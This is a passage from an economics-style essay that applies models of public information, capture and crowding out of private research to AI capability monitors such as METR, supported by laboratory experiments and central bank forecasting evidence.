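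A free public estimate hurts a trader who paid for private research, because market makers now know part of what she learned. It also helps her, because market makers with a good public estimate rely less on orders when setting prices. Her trades then move the price less, so she can trade more heavily on what she still knows and they don't. The benefit outweighs the harm as long as her own information is more than twice as precise as everything publicly known, including what was known before the estimate came out. Once public information passes that threshold, improving it further reduces her research.

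Suppose the price of information is constant and set so that her demand peaks at 10 units. She buys about 8.3 units when public precision is 1, 10 units when it is 5, and 6.9 units when it is 20. The rise is small compared with the eventual fall.

Aoyagi uses this to explain why firms that sell research also give some away. A free estimate can make clients willing to pay more for the paid one, as long as the free estimate is at most half as precise. A company selling detailed AI forecasts to investment funds could have the same motive to publish a free summary.

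Few readers of AI assessments are in the position of this trader, who trades enough to move the price and chooses how precise her information will be. A fund with large positions in AI companies might be, but a ministry or a think tank wouldn't. The fund would also keep its findings to itself. Some of what it learned would reach others through share prices, which become more informative in Aoyagi's model as public information improves. But share prices also reflect interest rates, competition and many other things, so they're a poor check on whether METR has measured AI progress correctly.

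### Forecasting what a government may change

An analyst may want to forecast something that a policymaker will try to alter. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) uses the example of inflation, which a central bank tries to hold near its target. For AI, the analyst might forecast how capable systems will be in two years, and the policymaker might be a government that slows development when progress looks too fast.

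A well-informed government that does this makes the outcome less variable, so the analyst has less reason to investigate. A better public estimate replaces some of her own evidence, as usual. But it also leads the government to rely less on its private evidence, and so to correct less of what the public estimate missed. That part of the outcome becomes more variable, so research into it becomes more valuable.

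Suppose the government tries to offset all of the deviation it expects from its target, its private evidence has a precision of 1, and the analyst pays 0.01 per unit. When public precision is t, she buys 10t/(t + 1) − t units, which is 4 when t is 1, about 4.7 when t is 2, 4 when t is 4, and none when t reaches 9. Without the government, she would have bought 9, 8, 6 and 1. Crowding in therefore happens over part of the range, but even at the peak she does far less research than she would if the government did not intervene.

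Whether better public information increases or reduces the analyst's research depends on what the government wants. If the government spends more on AI when progress looks fast, it amplifies the trend, and better public information always reduces her research. If its response is as strong as before but in the opposite direction, her research falls from 14 units to 8 as public precision rises from 1 to 4, a loss of two units for each unit of public precision added. An analyst forecasting under a government determined to win an AI race is probably closer to this case.

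Nieto-Barthaburu also considers a policymaker that publishes its own evidence. In the example where the government slows fast progress and t is 1, publishing doubles the forecaster's research from 4 units to 8. She can then predict how the government will react to its evidence and allow for that in her forecast, so the intervention no longer makes her own evidence less useful. If the government barely intervened, publishing would reduce her research, much as any other free estimate would.

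### A monitor that makes research cheaper

All these models treat the monitor's output as a number. An AI monitor can also publish the tasks it used, the code that scores them and the raw results. Someone who wants to check a claim then doesn't have to build everything from scratch, which lowers c, the resources needed for private precision. Other groups have already reused METR's time-horizon method.

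The formula from the Colombo and Femminis model shows how far c has to fall to cancel the crowding out:

τx = 1/√c − τy/(1 − α)

With α = 0.5, c = 0.01 and a public precision of 1, each party has 8 units of private precision. If public precision rises to 4 and nothing else changes, private precision falls to 2. To keep it at 8, 1/√c must rise from 10 to 16, so c must fall to about 0.0039. If c falls further, to 0.0025, each party has 12 units, and the monitor has increased private research.

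The fall needed depends heavily on α. In every row, public precision rises from 1 to 4 and the starting price is 0.01.

| α | Private precision at the start | Price that preserves it | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 9.3 | 0.0069 | 31% |
| 0 | 9 | 0.0059 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.0039 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.0016 | 84% |

At α = 0.5, the more precise estimate alone would raise the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.18. With the price also cut to 0.0039, the error falls to about 0.094.

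A monitor can also encourage private research by publishing tools that lower its start-up cost. The lone analyst who must spend 0.05 before learning anything stops investigating once public precision passes about 3.05. If the monitor's tools cut that cost to 0.01, she continues until public precision reaches 4.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that everyone's errors are independent. If 25 analysts rerun METR's tasks with METR's scoring code, they can catch a mistake in how METR ran the test, but a badly chosen set of tasks will mislead all of them in the same way. Raw data are more useful for finding this sort of problem, since analysts can drop suspect tasks or fit a different statistical model. But they still can't learn from the data how AI models would have done on tasks that METR left out.

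### When to expect crowding in

The most plausible way for an AI monitor to increase other people's research is to lower their research costs. This works for a lone analyst as well as a group, whatever the sign of α, and the monitor can do it through what it chooses to publish. The saving has to be large if the parties want to match each other, but a 60% cut seems plausible for someone who would otherwise have to design and validate a whole set of tasks. Such a cut is far-fetched when the obstacle is access, because METR's published conclusions don't make it easier for an outsider to examine Anthropic's confidential records.

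A monitor could also increase private research by reporting that a yes-or-no question is a close call, if its readers have a decision that depends on the answer and can still gather useful evidence. A report that AI is far below or far past a threshold should have the opposite effect. If such a report is confident but wrong, it discourages the research that might expose the mistake. A captured monitor that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore have good reason to make its findings sound settled.

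The conditions in the trading and forecasting models will hold for some funds and analysts, but probably not for most people who rely on METR or Epoch AI. A monitor that publishes a precise headline figure and little else is still likely to crowd out research by a typical government office or research group.

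## What a wrong or captured monitor costs

The monitor in the worked examples so far has been honest, and its errors have averaged zero over time. Suppose instead that its estimates have a constant bias b that nobody suspects. If θ counts the doublings in AI capability per year, b = 1 means that the monitor reports three doublings, on average, when there were two. An honest mistake, such as a badly chosen set of tasks, could cause this bias, and so could capture. The harm is the same in both cases while the bias stays hidden. The calculations are again new and use the Colombo–Femminis–Pavan model, so they apply to AI only by inference.

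### A bias that nobody suspects

With α still at 0.5 and the price of private precision still at 0.01, when public precision is 4, each party buys 2 units of its own and gives the monitor's estimate a weight of 0.8. A bias of 1 in that estimate moves every party's action by 0.8 in the same direction, which adds 0.64 (0.8 squared) to the mean squared error, raising it from 0.18 to 0.82. With no monitor, the error would be 0.10.

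If the parties had still bought the 10 units they buy when there is no monitor, they would have given the monitor's estimate a weight of only 0.44, and the same bias would have added about 0.20.

| Public precision | Private precision | Weight on the monitor | Mean squared error if it is honest | Added by a bias of 1 | Added if private precision had stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
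| 2 | 6 | 40% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Until the parties stop investigating, the monitor's weight is its precision divided by 5. The damage grows with the square of the weight and the square of the bias, so doubling the precision quadruples the damage from a given bias. A bias of 0.5 at a public precision of 4 adds only 0.16.

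Some of this damage arises because the parties give the monitor more weight than its accuracy justifies, and the rest because they have stopped doing research. Parties who hold 10 units of private precision and care only about accuracy would give the monitor a weight of 29%, and its bias would cause about 0.08 of damage. The wish to match others raises the damage to 0.20, and the loss of 8 units of private precision raises it to 0.64. Overweighting therefore adds 0.12 and lost research adds 0.44. If the lost research is counted first, it adds 0.36 and overweighting adds 0.20. In either order, lost research accounts for at least 65% of the increase.

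So reminding people not to take METR's graph too seriously would help only a little. Most of the harm comes from nobody gathering other evidence, and readers can't give more weight to evidence they don't have.

### The chance of capture

Suppose that the monitor is captured with probability p, that capture gives it a bias of 1, and that nobody considers this possibility. At a public precision of 5, the parties do no research of their own. An honest monitor lowers group loss (half the mean squared error plus research costs) from 0.15 to 0.10. Capture adds 1 to the mean squared error and so 0.5 to group loss, which means the risk of capture raises expected group loss by 0.5p. At p = 0.10 this increase is 0.05, which cancels the benefit of having the monitor.

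If capture produced a bias of 2, a 2.5% chance of capture would be enough to cancel the benefit. With a bias of 0.5, the chance would have to be 40%. With a bias below about 0.32, the group would still benefit even if capture were certain, because it saves so much on research.

The break-even chance also depends on how precise the monitor is when it's honest. It is lowest, leaving the group most exposed, when the monitor is just good enough for everyone to stop checking. For a bias of 1, it falls from 25% at a public precision of 2 to 12.5% at 4 and 10% at 5, then rises to 20% at 10. At that bias it never exceeds 30%, however precise the monitor becomes.

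These figures leave out the harm to people outside the group, written here as k per unit of squared error. The calculation is easiest at a public precision of 10, where an honest monitor leaves the mean squared error at 0.10 and reduces the group's loss by 0.10. The expected loss from capture is then (0.5 + k)p. The break-even value of p falls from 20% when k is 0 to 10% when k is 0.5, and to 1.8% when k is 5. Nobody seems to have estimated p for an AI monitor. But putting it below 2% would take a lot of confidence for a body that depends on AI developers for access, as METR does, or on the companies it assesses for money, as credit rating agencies do.

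Readers who know about the risk of capture can protect themselves even if they don't know which way the bias would go. The direction seems uncertain in AI, since a developer looking for investors may want progress to look fast, and one trying to avoid regulation may want it to look slow. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of capture, p, is 0.10 and that a bias of 1 is equally likely in either direction. At a public precision of 5, the honest error has a variance of 0.2. The chance of capture adds 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, for a total of 0.3, so the effective precision is about 3.3. Private precision then rises from zero to 10 − 2 × 3.3, or about 3.3.

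If the group suspects capture, the monitor's weight falls to 67%, and the bias from any capture adds 0.44 to the mean squared error instead of 1. Group loss is about 0.117, so the monitor is worth having again, even though the chance of capture is still the 10% that cancelled its benefit when nobody suspected it.

This calculation approximates the monitor's error with a bell curve. A small chance of capture actually produces mostly ordinary errors and a few large ones, so readers with evidence of their own could do slightly better by trusting the monitor less when its estimate is far from theirs.

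### Reports that an interested party commissions

Doubt can help readers in another way if the interested party also decides what the report measures. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy, the firm makes a profit of 1 from a large investment and 0.75 from a small one. In a bad economy, it loses 1 on a large investment and 0.25 on a small one. It therefore makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, a small one if it is between 25% and 75% sure, and none otherwise.

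The leader commissions a report from the central bank and announces how the bank will produce it. In the paper, the bank's credibility is the probability that it produces the report as announced. Otherwise, the leader secretly chooses what the bank reports. The firm knows this probability but can't tell whether the leader chose the report.

A leader whose bank is fully credible orders a vague report, which gives good news in three-quarters of good economies and a quarter of bad ones. Good news makes the firm 75% sure that the economy is good, just sure enough to make a large investment. Bad news leaves it 25% sure, just sure enough to make a small one. The firm expects a profit of 0.25, the same as it would earn from a small investment with no report.

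If credibility is two-thirds, this vague report no longer works. The firm knows that the leader always sends good news when she interferes, so it would be only 62.5% sure that good news was true. The leader therefore has to order a report that reveals the truth whenever the bank is independent. The firm is then exactly 75% sure that good news is true and certain that bad news is, and its expected profit rises to 0.33.

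| Credibility | Average investment (large = 2, small = 1) | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the firm's gain productive mistrust. When credibility is just below two-thirds, even a fully revealing report can't make the firm 75% sure, so the leader does no better than by telling it nothing. Average investment drops suddenly from 1.33 to 1, and the firm loses its gain. Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust and prove that one can occur at some level of credibility unless the interested party would get its best outcome by always revealing the truth.

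The firm gains only because it knows how credible the bank is. Suppose it believes the bank is fully credible when the bank's credibility is really two-thirds. The leader can then keep the vague report and send good news whenever she interferes. The firm's expected profit falls to about 0.17, which is half of what it would earn if it knew the bank's true credibility and less than it would earn with no report.

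Productive mistrust also requires that a fully credible sender would leave some bad news unclear. When the reader has only a yes-or-no decision, the sender's best report already makes bad news completely clear, so that good news is as persuasive as possible. Lower credibility cannot make the bad news any clearer. A government deciding only whether to allow an AI system's release would therefore gain nothing from doubting the monitor in this way, though one choosing among several levels of precaution might.

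The closest parallel in AI is a developer that invites an outside body to review it and helps set the scope. If readers suspect the reviewer might give in to pressure, the developer has a reason to agree to a more revealing review. It also has a reason to protect the reviewer's independence, because in the model an interested party never does worse when its institution is more credible. In an earlier version of the paper, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019) show that a sender trying to persuade the public especially wants reports to be immune to influence when the truth is bad, because good news is persuasive only if the sender couldn't have faked it. But once a bad finding exists, the developer would still rather suppress it.

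Publishing only verifiable results isn't a complete safeguard. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models a sender who privately runs experiments and chooses which results to disclose. The receiver can verify the disclosed results but doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. Under general conditions, the sender still does as well as one who could commit to a report in advance. A developer that published only true benchmark scores could therefore still select the ones that suit it.

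### A monitor that learns from its readers

A monitor can also become less accurate because the people who trust it have stopped investigating. In *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, Morris and Shin (2005) study how a central bank learns less from watching people once they act on its estimates. The same feedback appears in Wong's model.

In the main model, the average action is wθ + (1 − w)y, where w is the weight that parties put on their own evidence and y is the monitor's estimate. The monitor can subtract (1 − w)y, which leaves wθ. If it observes the average action with some error, dividing by w to recover θ magnifies that error, so the precision of what it learns is proportional to w². At a public precision of 2, w is 0.6, and the monitor learns 36% as much as it would if parties ignored its estimate. At 4 it learns 4% as much, and at 5 it learns nothing.

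In Morris and Shin's own model, people again get private evidence without having to work for it. The true state changes randomly each period, so the bank's estimate of it can have a precision of at most 1, even if the bank sees everyone's actions perfectly. With the parameters from one of their charts, and if the bank observes the average action with a precision of 10, its estimate has a precision of about 0.92 when it keeps its estimates private but only 0.51 when it publishes them. Even if people don't want to match each other, publishing lowers the precision to about 0.80.

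Morris and Shin add that a flawed consensus can last longer in these conditions, because people whose own evidence contradicts it act on that evidence less. The monitor may also mistake agreement it caused for independent confirmation. When w is 0.2 and the monitor has a bias of 1, its readers' average view differs from its own by only 0.2. For this reason, a survey of experts who had all studied METR's graph would be a weak check on the graph.

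It is uncertain whether any of this has happened to a real central bank, and Morris and Shin call their argument on that point conjectural. Two economists who commented on the paper doubted that it mattered much for monetary policy. Benjamin Friedman argued that when a central bank announces what it will do, its announcement should replace private opinions, since the bank's actions shape the outcome. Christopher Sims thought the models were better suited to government programmes that publish data. These objections are reasonable for central banks, but they make the paper more relevant to AI, because METR doesn't set the pace of AI progress and so is closer to a statistics office than to a central bank.

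The danger is greatest for a body that relies heavily on other people's work. For example, a reviewer might get 2 units of precision a year from its own tests, and be able to get another 20 by watching parties who ignored it. All its evidence goes out of date after a year. If its precision is 2 this year, the parties hold 6 units each and w is 0.6, so it gains 7.2 units from them and reaches 9.2 next year. But at 9.2 nobody investigates, so its precision falls back to 2 the year after.

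If the parties notice that the reviewer's precision has fallen, they start investigating again and the cycle repeats. If they still believe it is 9.2, nobody has a reason to resume investigating, and it stays at 2. Their mean squared error is then 0.5, although they think it is about 0.11. That is five times the error they would have without the reviewer, even though nobody has captured it and its estimates are unbiased.

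Readers can also end up knowing less. Amador and Weill (2008), in *Learning from Prices*, point out that public information still reduces people's overall uncertainty in Morris and Shin's model. They show that this can change when people also use private knowledge to interpret what they see. In their model, prices depend on productivity and the money supply, and each household has some private knowledge of the money supply, which helps it work out how much of a price change comes from productivity.

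A new public statistic leads households to rely less on this private knowledge, so prices reflect less of it. Each household then learns less from its own reading of prices, and so relies on that reading even less. This can continue until households have lost more information than the statistic gave them. Amador and Weill find that slightly improving public information about one of these factors does harm when that information is limited compared with what people know privately. In their model, an early, rough public estimate is therefore more likely to do harm than a precise one.

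Share prices could play a similar role for AI, since they depend on both AI progress and financial conditions. An investor who knows more than most about financial conditions can learn about AI progress from share prices, but only while other investors are trading on their own evidence.

The long-run effect of early public information depends on how people learn from each other. *Learning from private and public observations of others' actions* finds that when people learn only from something everyone sees, such as a market price, an early release of public information leaves them better informed at every later date. When they also learn privately, for example through local contacts, more public information at the start reduces what they know in the long run. AI analysts surely learn a good deal from private conversations, so the second result probably applies to them.

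### Why recovery is slow

In the main model, the parties resume investigating as soon as the monitor's precision falls. In practice they would first have to notice the problem, which a party can do by comparing the monitor's estimates with its own. Suppose the monitor's bias is 1, and a party becomes suspicious when the average gap between the two sets of estimates is twice what chance alone would typically produce. If errors are independent across reports, this takes 4 × (1/τy + 1/τx) reports, where τy is public precision and τx is the party's own.

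At a public precision of 4, a party that had kept 10 units would need two reports to detect the bias, and a party with 2 units needs three. At 4.75, the second party has only half a unit left and needs nine reports, which take most of a decade if they are annual. At 5, it has nothing to compare the reports with and learns of the bias only when events contradict the monitor.

Noticing the problem may not be enough to bring investigators back. The analyst in the earlier example pays 0.04 per unit of precision after a start-up cost of 0.05. If she already has a team and access to a developer, she has paid the start-up cost, so she keeps investigating until public precision reaches 5. Once she has let the team go, she would have to pay the start-up cost again, which isn't worthwhile until public precision falls below about 3.05. If doubts about the monitor reduce public precision from 5 to 4,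 she stays out, even though she was still investigating when it first rose to 4.

Wanting to match others can have the same effect. In Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp's all-or-nothing example, a group in which nobody investigates can stay that way until public precision drops below 2.5, because no party wants to be the only one investigating.

Rebuilding also takes time, because governments and research groups would have to hire staff, develop tests and persuade developers to give them access. Suppose readers abandon a captured monitor and each can build up 2 units of private precision a year. Their mean squared error is 0.5 in the first year and 0.25 in the second, and doesn't return to 0.10 until the fifth. Even allowing for lower research spending in the meantime, the group loses about 0.12 more than if it had never stopped investigating. An honest monitor with a precision of 5 takes almost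 two and a half years to save the group that much.

People would also have little to learn from each other at first. *Learning from Private and Public Observation of Other's Actions* (Amador and Weill, 2006) identifies conditions in which learning from others' behaviour starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows again as people approach the truth. A group that has just resumed gathering its own evidence would be in the slow early stage.

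### When one monitor still beats many private inquiries

People might still be better off with a monitor, because their own inquiries might be poor. Colombo and Femminis made a strong case for precise public information, but they assume that the policymaker is honest and that everyone knows how precise the signal is.

When the price of private evidence is 0.01 per unit, the parties do well on their own, but at higher prices they would know much less without a monitor. The next table keeps α at 0.5 and public precision at 5, and assumes that nobody suspects capture and that it produces a bias of 1.

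| Price per unit | Precision each party buys with no monitor | Mean squared error with no monitor | The monitor improves accuracy if the chance of capture is below | It lowers group loss if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | never improves it | 10% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 | no gain even at 0% | 40% |
| 0.09 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 10% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 30% | lowers it even at 100% |

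Relying on the monitor makes sense for a government office or an independent analyst for whom investigating is expensive, unless the monitor is quite likely to be captured. The case for relying on it is much weaker for developers, who can study their own progress cheaply.

The number of inquiries also matters, because independent errors tend to cancel when averaged. If 25 analysts each have a precision of 10 and make independent errors, the error in their average has a variance of 0.004, and an honest monitor would need a precision of 250 to match it. But analysts who can test only released models, often with the same public benchmarks, won't make fully independent errors. If half the variance of each analyst's error comes from a shared source, the variance of their average error is 0.052, and a monitor needs a precision of only about 19 to match it.

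A well-funded monitor with good access could plausibly meet that target, as long as it stays honest. But if capture introduces a bias of 1 and no one suspects the risk, a chance of capture above about 5% would make even an otherwise perfect monitor less accurate, on average, than the 25 analysts with their shared mistakes.

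## Laboratory markets and central bank forecasts

The harm a monitor can do by publishing wrong estimates depends on how much research people give up when they can read those estimates for free. Economists have measured this in laboratories by offering to sell information to students who also got some for free. Outside the laboratory, the closest case to METR is probably a central bank that publishes forecasts, but the evidence on central banks is much less direct.

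### How better announcements can make prices worse

*Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information in Financial Markets* (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011) models traders who bet on a central bank's future interest rate. All traders see the bank's announcements, and each can also buy a private forecast. Those who buy one trade on it, which moves the price, so the price combines information from all the purchased forecasts. The other traders can learn from the price, but only partly, because random changes in the asset's supply also affect it.

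When the announcements improve, fewer traders pay for private forecasts. The table applies the model's formulas with a private forecast precision of 0.5, a forecast cost of 0.5, a risk tolerance of 2 and a variance of 2 in the supply of the asset. Public precision includes everything that all traders know.

| Public precision | Traders who buy a forecast | Variance of the price's error |
|---|---|---|
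| 0.27 | 100% | 1.41 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 1.55 |
| 0.70 | 38% | 1.79 |
| 0.77 | 0% | 2.14 |
| 1.05 | 0% | 1.41 |

In each of the first four rows, a trader who buys no forecast gets a total precision of 0.77 from public information and the price combined. As the announcements improve, she learns more from them and less from the price, by exactly the same amount. The price becomes a worse guide to the interest rate because fewer traders have forecasts of their own.

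Nobody in this model wants to match anyone else. The lone analyst didn't either, and a better public estimate saved her money without making her less accurate. But accuracy suffers in this model because each trader's research also helps everyone who watches the price, and nobody pays the trader for that benefit.

If the bank cares only about accurate prices, it may do best to withhold some information. With these numbers, a bank that could raise public precision to any level between 0.27 and 1.05 should choose 0.27. Kool and colleagues reach the same conclusion for banks with information of middling quality. They also find that crowding out can occur when public information is more precise than private information, which they consider the likely case.

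### What students bought

Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information in an Experimental Asset Market*, tested this model in six sessions with 16 to 20 participants each, almost all students at Utrecht University. In each of 25 rounds, participants traded an asset that paid 200 units of laboratory money on average, with a standard deviation of 70. Everyone saw a free public signal of the payout. Each participant could also pay 120 units, or 1% of the expected value of her assets, for one private signal whose error had a standard deviation of 40. They traded for two and a half minutes and then learned the payout.

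Middeldorp and Rosenkranz took several of these values from real markets. The private signal, for example, was as accurate as economists' year-ahead forecasts of the US central bank's interest rate. The accuracy of the public signal changed from round to round, in random order. The results leave out the first five rounds of each session, when students were still learning how the market worked.

| Standard deviation of the public signal's error | Its precision, as a multiple of the private signal's | Median share who bought the private signal | Average error of all public information | Average error of the market price |
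|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.2 | 69.4% | 44.1 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 52.5% | 22.0 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 16 | 19.4% | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 64 | 19.9% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 8.1% | 0.8 | 9.7 |

The evidence of crowding out is strong, because the same people faced every level of public precision and saw exactly what a private signal would add. Most of the fall is between the second and third rows. It seems plausible that METR's estimates are several times as precise as anything an outside analyst could afford, which would put that analyst somewhere between those rows.

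The evidence that prices got worse is weaker. Between the same two rows, the average price error rises from 15.7 to 19.1, as the model predicts for a period of sharp crowding out. But across all six sessions, the rise could easily be chance (p = 0.54). It becomes statistically significant if Middeldorp and Rosenkranz leave out the first session (p = 0.03), but that was the only session without a rise, so leaving it out makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They justify the exclusion on the grounds that this session had the fewest and least experienced traders. In the three sessions with the most experienced traders, the rise is significant on the price measure in the table (p = 0.04) but not on the average trading price (p = 0.13).

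Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020), in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, let traders buy as many private signals as they could afford. Their 118 students at Universitat Jaume I in Spain traded in three-minute markets, usually with 15 people in each. The asset paid either 10 or 0, with equal odds. A private signal cost 4 units and pointed to the right answer 80% of the time. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues ran 20 markets under each of four conditions:

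- no free signal
- a public signal that was right 80% of the time
- a public signal that was right 70% of the time
- a free signal that was right 80% of the time and the same for everyone, although no trader knew that the others had received the same one

Traders bought fewer signals in all three conditions with free information. An earlier version, *Crowding out effect and traders' overreliance on public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforn, Alfarano and colleagues, 2018), gives test statistics that let us roughly estimate the size of the effect. If we randomly pick one market with no free signal and one with the 80% public signal, the traders with no free signal bought more signals per person about 81% of the time. With the 70% public signal, the figure is about 97%.

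The share of traders who bought any signals didn't change detectably, but each buyer bought fewer. In the Utrecht experiment, by contrast, nobody could buy more than one signal, so traders could cut back only by buying none. Someone looking for crowding out among AI analysts could miss it by counting only how many groups still run tests, and not how much testing each group does.

Oddly, the less accurate public signal reduced purchases more. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues suggest that traders buy private signals to get ahead of others, and have more reason to do so when the public signal is as good as a private one. That may be right, but each condition had only two groups of traders, and each group took part in ten markets. Differences between the groups could explain part of the difference between conditions, and the statistical tests, which compare 20 markets with 20, probably overstate how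 certain the results are.

### Lost research or too much trust

Prices were least accurate with the 80% public signal. By the end of trading, they were on average about 3 units away from the asset's true value with that signal, about 2 with the 70% signal, and about 1 with no free signal.

The public signal seems to have made prices less accurate because traders knew that everyone had seen it, not because they did less research. When traders didn't know that they shared a free signal, they bought even fewer private signals than they did with the 80% public one, yet prices were about as accurate as with no free signal. A trader who expects others to price the asset around the public signal can make money by trading near that price, even if her own evidence points elsewhere. Even when the public signal was right, prices stayed too close to it. They were around 8, the value it implied on its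 own, when the evidence in the market justified a price close to 10.

This is only weak evidence against the calculation for a biased monitor, in which most of the harm came from lost research. Private signals were so plentiful in the experiment that losing some made little difference. If 15 traders each buy one signal, about 12 will point to the right answer and 3 to the wrong one. Together, those signals make the right answer roughly 260,000 times as likely as the wrong one. The traders could have bought half as many signals and still collectively known the answer. In AI, where a few groups have useful evidence and some of it is confidential, losing half might matter much more.

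Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues cite experiments by Cornand and Heinemann, and by Shapiro and colleagues, in which players had an explicit reason to match each other. The players gave the public signal too much weight, but less than theory predicts fully rational players would give it. If AI analysts behave similarly, the weights in the Colombo–Femminis–Pavan model are somewhat too high.

Ruiz-Buforn, Alfarano and Morone, in *Welfare effects of public information in a laboratory financial market*, use the 2018 data to show that public information always raised total profits because traders spent less on signals. Trading only moves money between traders, so the group was almost bound to profit more when it spent less on signals. Nobody outside the laboratory relied on the prices, so the result doesn't account for any harm to outsiders.

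### Free information that hasn't arrived yet

A promise of free information can increase research. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (2023), Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues asked 72 students in Guatemala and 84 in California to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of the jar's 100 balls matched its colour. In every round, each student saw four randomly drawn balls for free and could buy up to five more, at a price that varied by round. The treatments differed only in how many of the free balls students saw before deciding how many to buy.

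Suppose a student has seen three red balls and one blue, with no more free balls to come. There is about a 69% chance that the jar is red. One more ball can't change her guess, and two can at most produce a tie, so she should buy nothing unless she is willing to pay for three. Now suppose she has seen two red balls and knows that two more free ones are coming. The probability is still 69%, but buying one extra ball could now be useful, because it would break the tie if both free balls are blue.

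If the evidence so far is evenly split, the prediction reverses. A single ball is enough to break the tie, but it is worth less if free balls will probably break it anyway.

| Balls seen before buying | Free balls still to come | Bought at least one (comparing different students) | Bought at least one (same 84 students throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of one colour, 1 of the other | 0 | 34.5% | 31% |
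| 2 of one colour | 2 | 53.5% | 41% |
| 2 of each colour | 0 | 74.7% | 66% |
| 1 of each colour | 2 | 66.1% | 56% |
| none | 4 | 54.7% | 45% |

The first two rows show crowding in and the last three show crowding out, much as Aycinena and colleagues predicted. The effect on how much the students bought was smaller. In the comparison between different students, the average rose from 0.85 balls in the first row to 1.17 in the second. Despite the extra purchases, the share of correct guesses rose only from 71% to 73%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

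All the students got four free balls, so the experiment tests the effect of timing and doesn't show whether people would do more research with a monitor than without one. But it suggests that a government that leans towards a decision, and expects a METR report before it has to commit, might do some research that it wouldn't do once the report was out. This applies only to choices between distinct options, such as whether to allow a release. A government choosing how much to spend on preparation can adjust the amount a little in response to any evidence, so even a small study is useful when no more evidence is expected.

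Aycinena and colleagues see a hint of the same effect in court. In a field experiment in Arizona, more jurors seemed to disengage when the court let them discuss the evidence during the trial instead of waiting until the end. Waiting may have kept them attentive because they knew they would hear other jurors' views later, but jurors who talk early could lose interest for many other reasons.

### Central banks and the people who forecast alongside them

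Central banks publish assessments that banks, investors and newspapers can read for free, and many of these readers employ economists who could reach their own view. Researchers usually can't see how much research those economists do, so they look at how accurate private forecasts are and how much they differ from one another.

Most of the older evidence is encouraging. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz review studies that compare forecasts or market prices before and after a central bank became more open, as when the US Federal Reserve began announcing its interest rate decisions in February 1994. In most of these studies, markets and forecasters became better at predicting interest rates. In a study of 24 countries, Middeldorp finds that greater transparency is associated with smaller forecast errors and steadier interest rates. Another study finds that after Norway's central bank began publishing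 forecasts of its own interest rate, markets moved less on the days it announced its decisions.

These results are a poor guide to AI monitors. A central bank sets the interest rate that everyone is trying to predict, so announcing its plans can improve forecasts even if every private economist stops work. METR doesn't control AI progress. Forecasts of inflation or growth are a better comparison, since a central bank influences these but doesn't set them.

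Lustenberger and Rossi (2020), in *Does Central Bank Transparency and Communication Affect Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts?*, study professional financial and macroeconomic forecasts from a large sample of countries over a long period. They find that transparency has limited effects on accuracy and disagreement, and that these effects vary by country and by what people are forecasting. More communication is associated with larger errors and more disagreement. These results fit poorly with the optimistic studies, and they have the advantage of covering more than interest rates.

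Larger errors are what we'd expect if communication crowded out research. More disagreement is harder to explain. In the main Colombo–Femminis–Pavan example, raising public precision from 0 to 4 makes estimates worse but cuts the part of the error due to disagreement from 0.10 to 0.02, because everyone moves towards the same public estimate. Other explanations predict different combinations:

| What might be happening | Forecast errors | Disagreement |
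|---|---|---|
| Public information improves and private research stays the same | usually fall | falls |
| Public information crowds out research by similar parties | rise, until research stops | falls |
| Some parties stop investigating and others continue, as in Wong's model | rise | can rise |
| The economy becomes harder to predict, so the central bank says more | rise | rises |

Lustenberger and Rossi's result matches the last two rows. Wong's model is plausible, but the simplest explanation may be the last one, since central banks have a lot to explain in a crisis, when forecasting is also hardest. Frequent communication might also confuse people.

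The table also shows why falling disagreement is weak evidence that people are better informed. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz cite research by Ehrmann, Eijffinger and Fratzscher, who found that forecasts in twelve advanced economies moved closer together as central banks became more transparent. The forecasters may all have learned more, or they may have started copying the same source. Their agreement is consistent with both explanations, but their errors could help show which is right.

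Forward guidance, in which a central bank describes the likely path of its future policy, is a more specific test. Lustenberger and Rossi (2018), in *More Frequent Central Bank Communication Worsens Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, report that forward guidance after the 2008 financial crisis had no effect on errors or disagreement in forecasts of long-term interest rates, and only a weak effect on disagreement about short-term rates. These results show no sign of large-scale crowding out, although better public information could have improved forecasts enough to offset the harm from reduced research.

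They also cite their own evidence that public information was less precise than private information under forward guidance. If so, one condition for the harm Morris and Shin described was at least partly met. But that harm requires public information to be less than an eighth as precise as private information, and "less precise" could also describe a much smaller gap.

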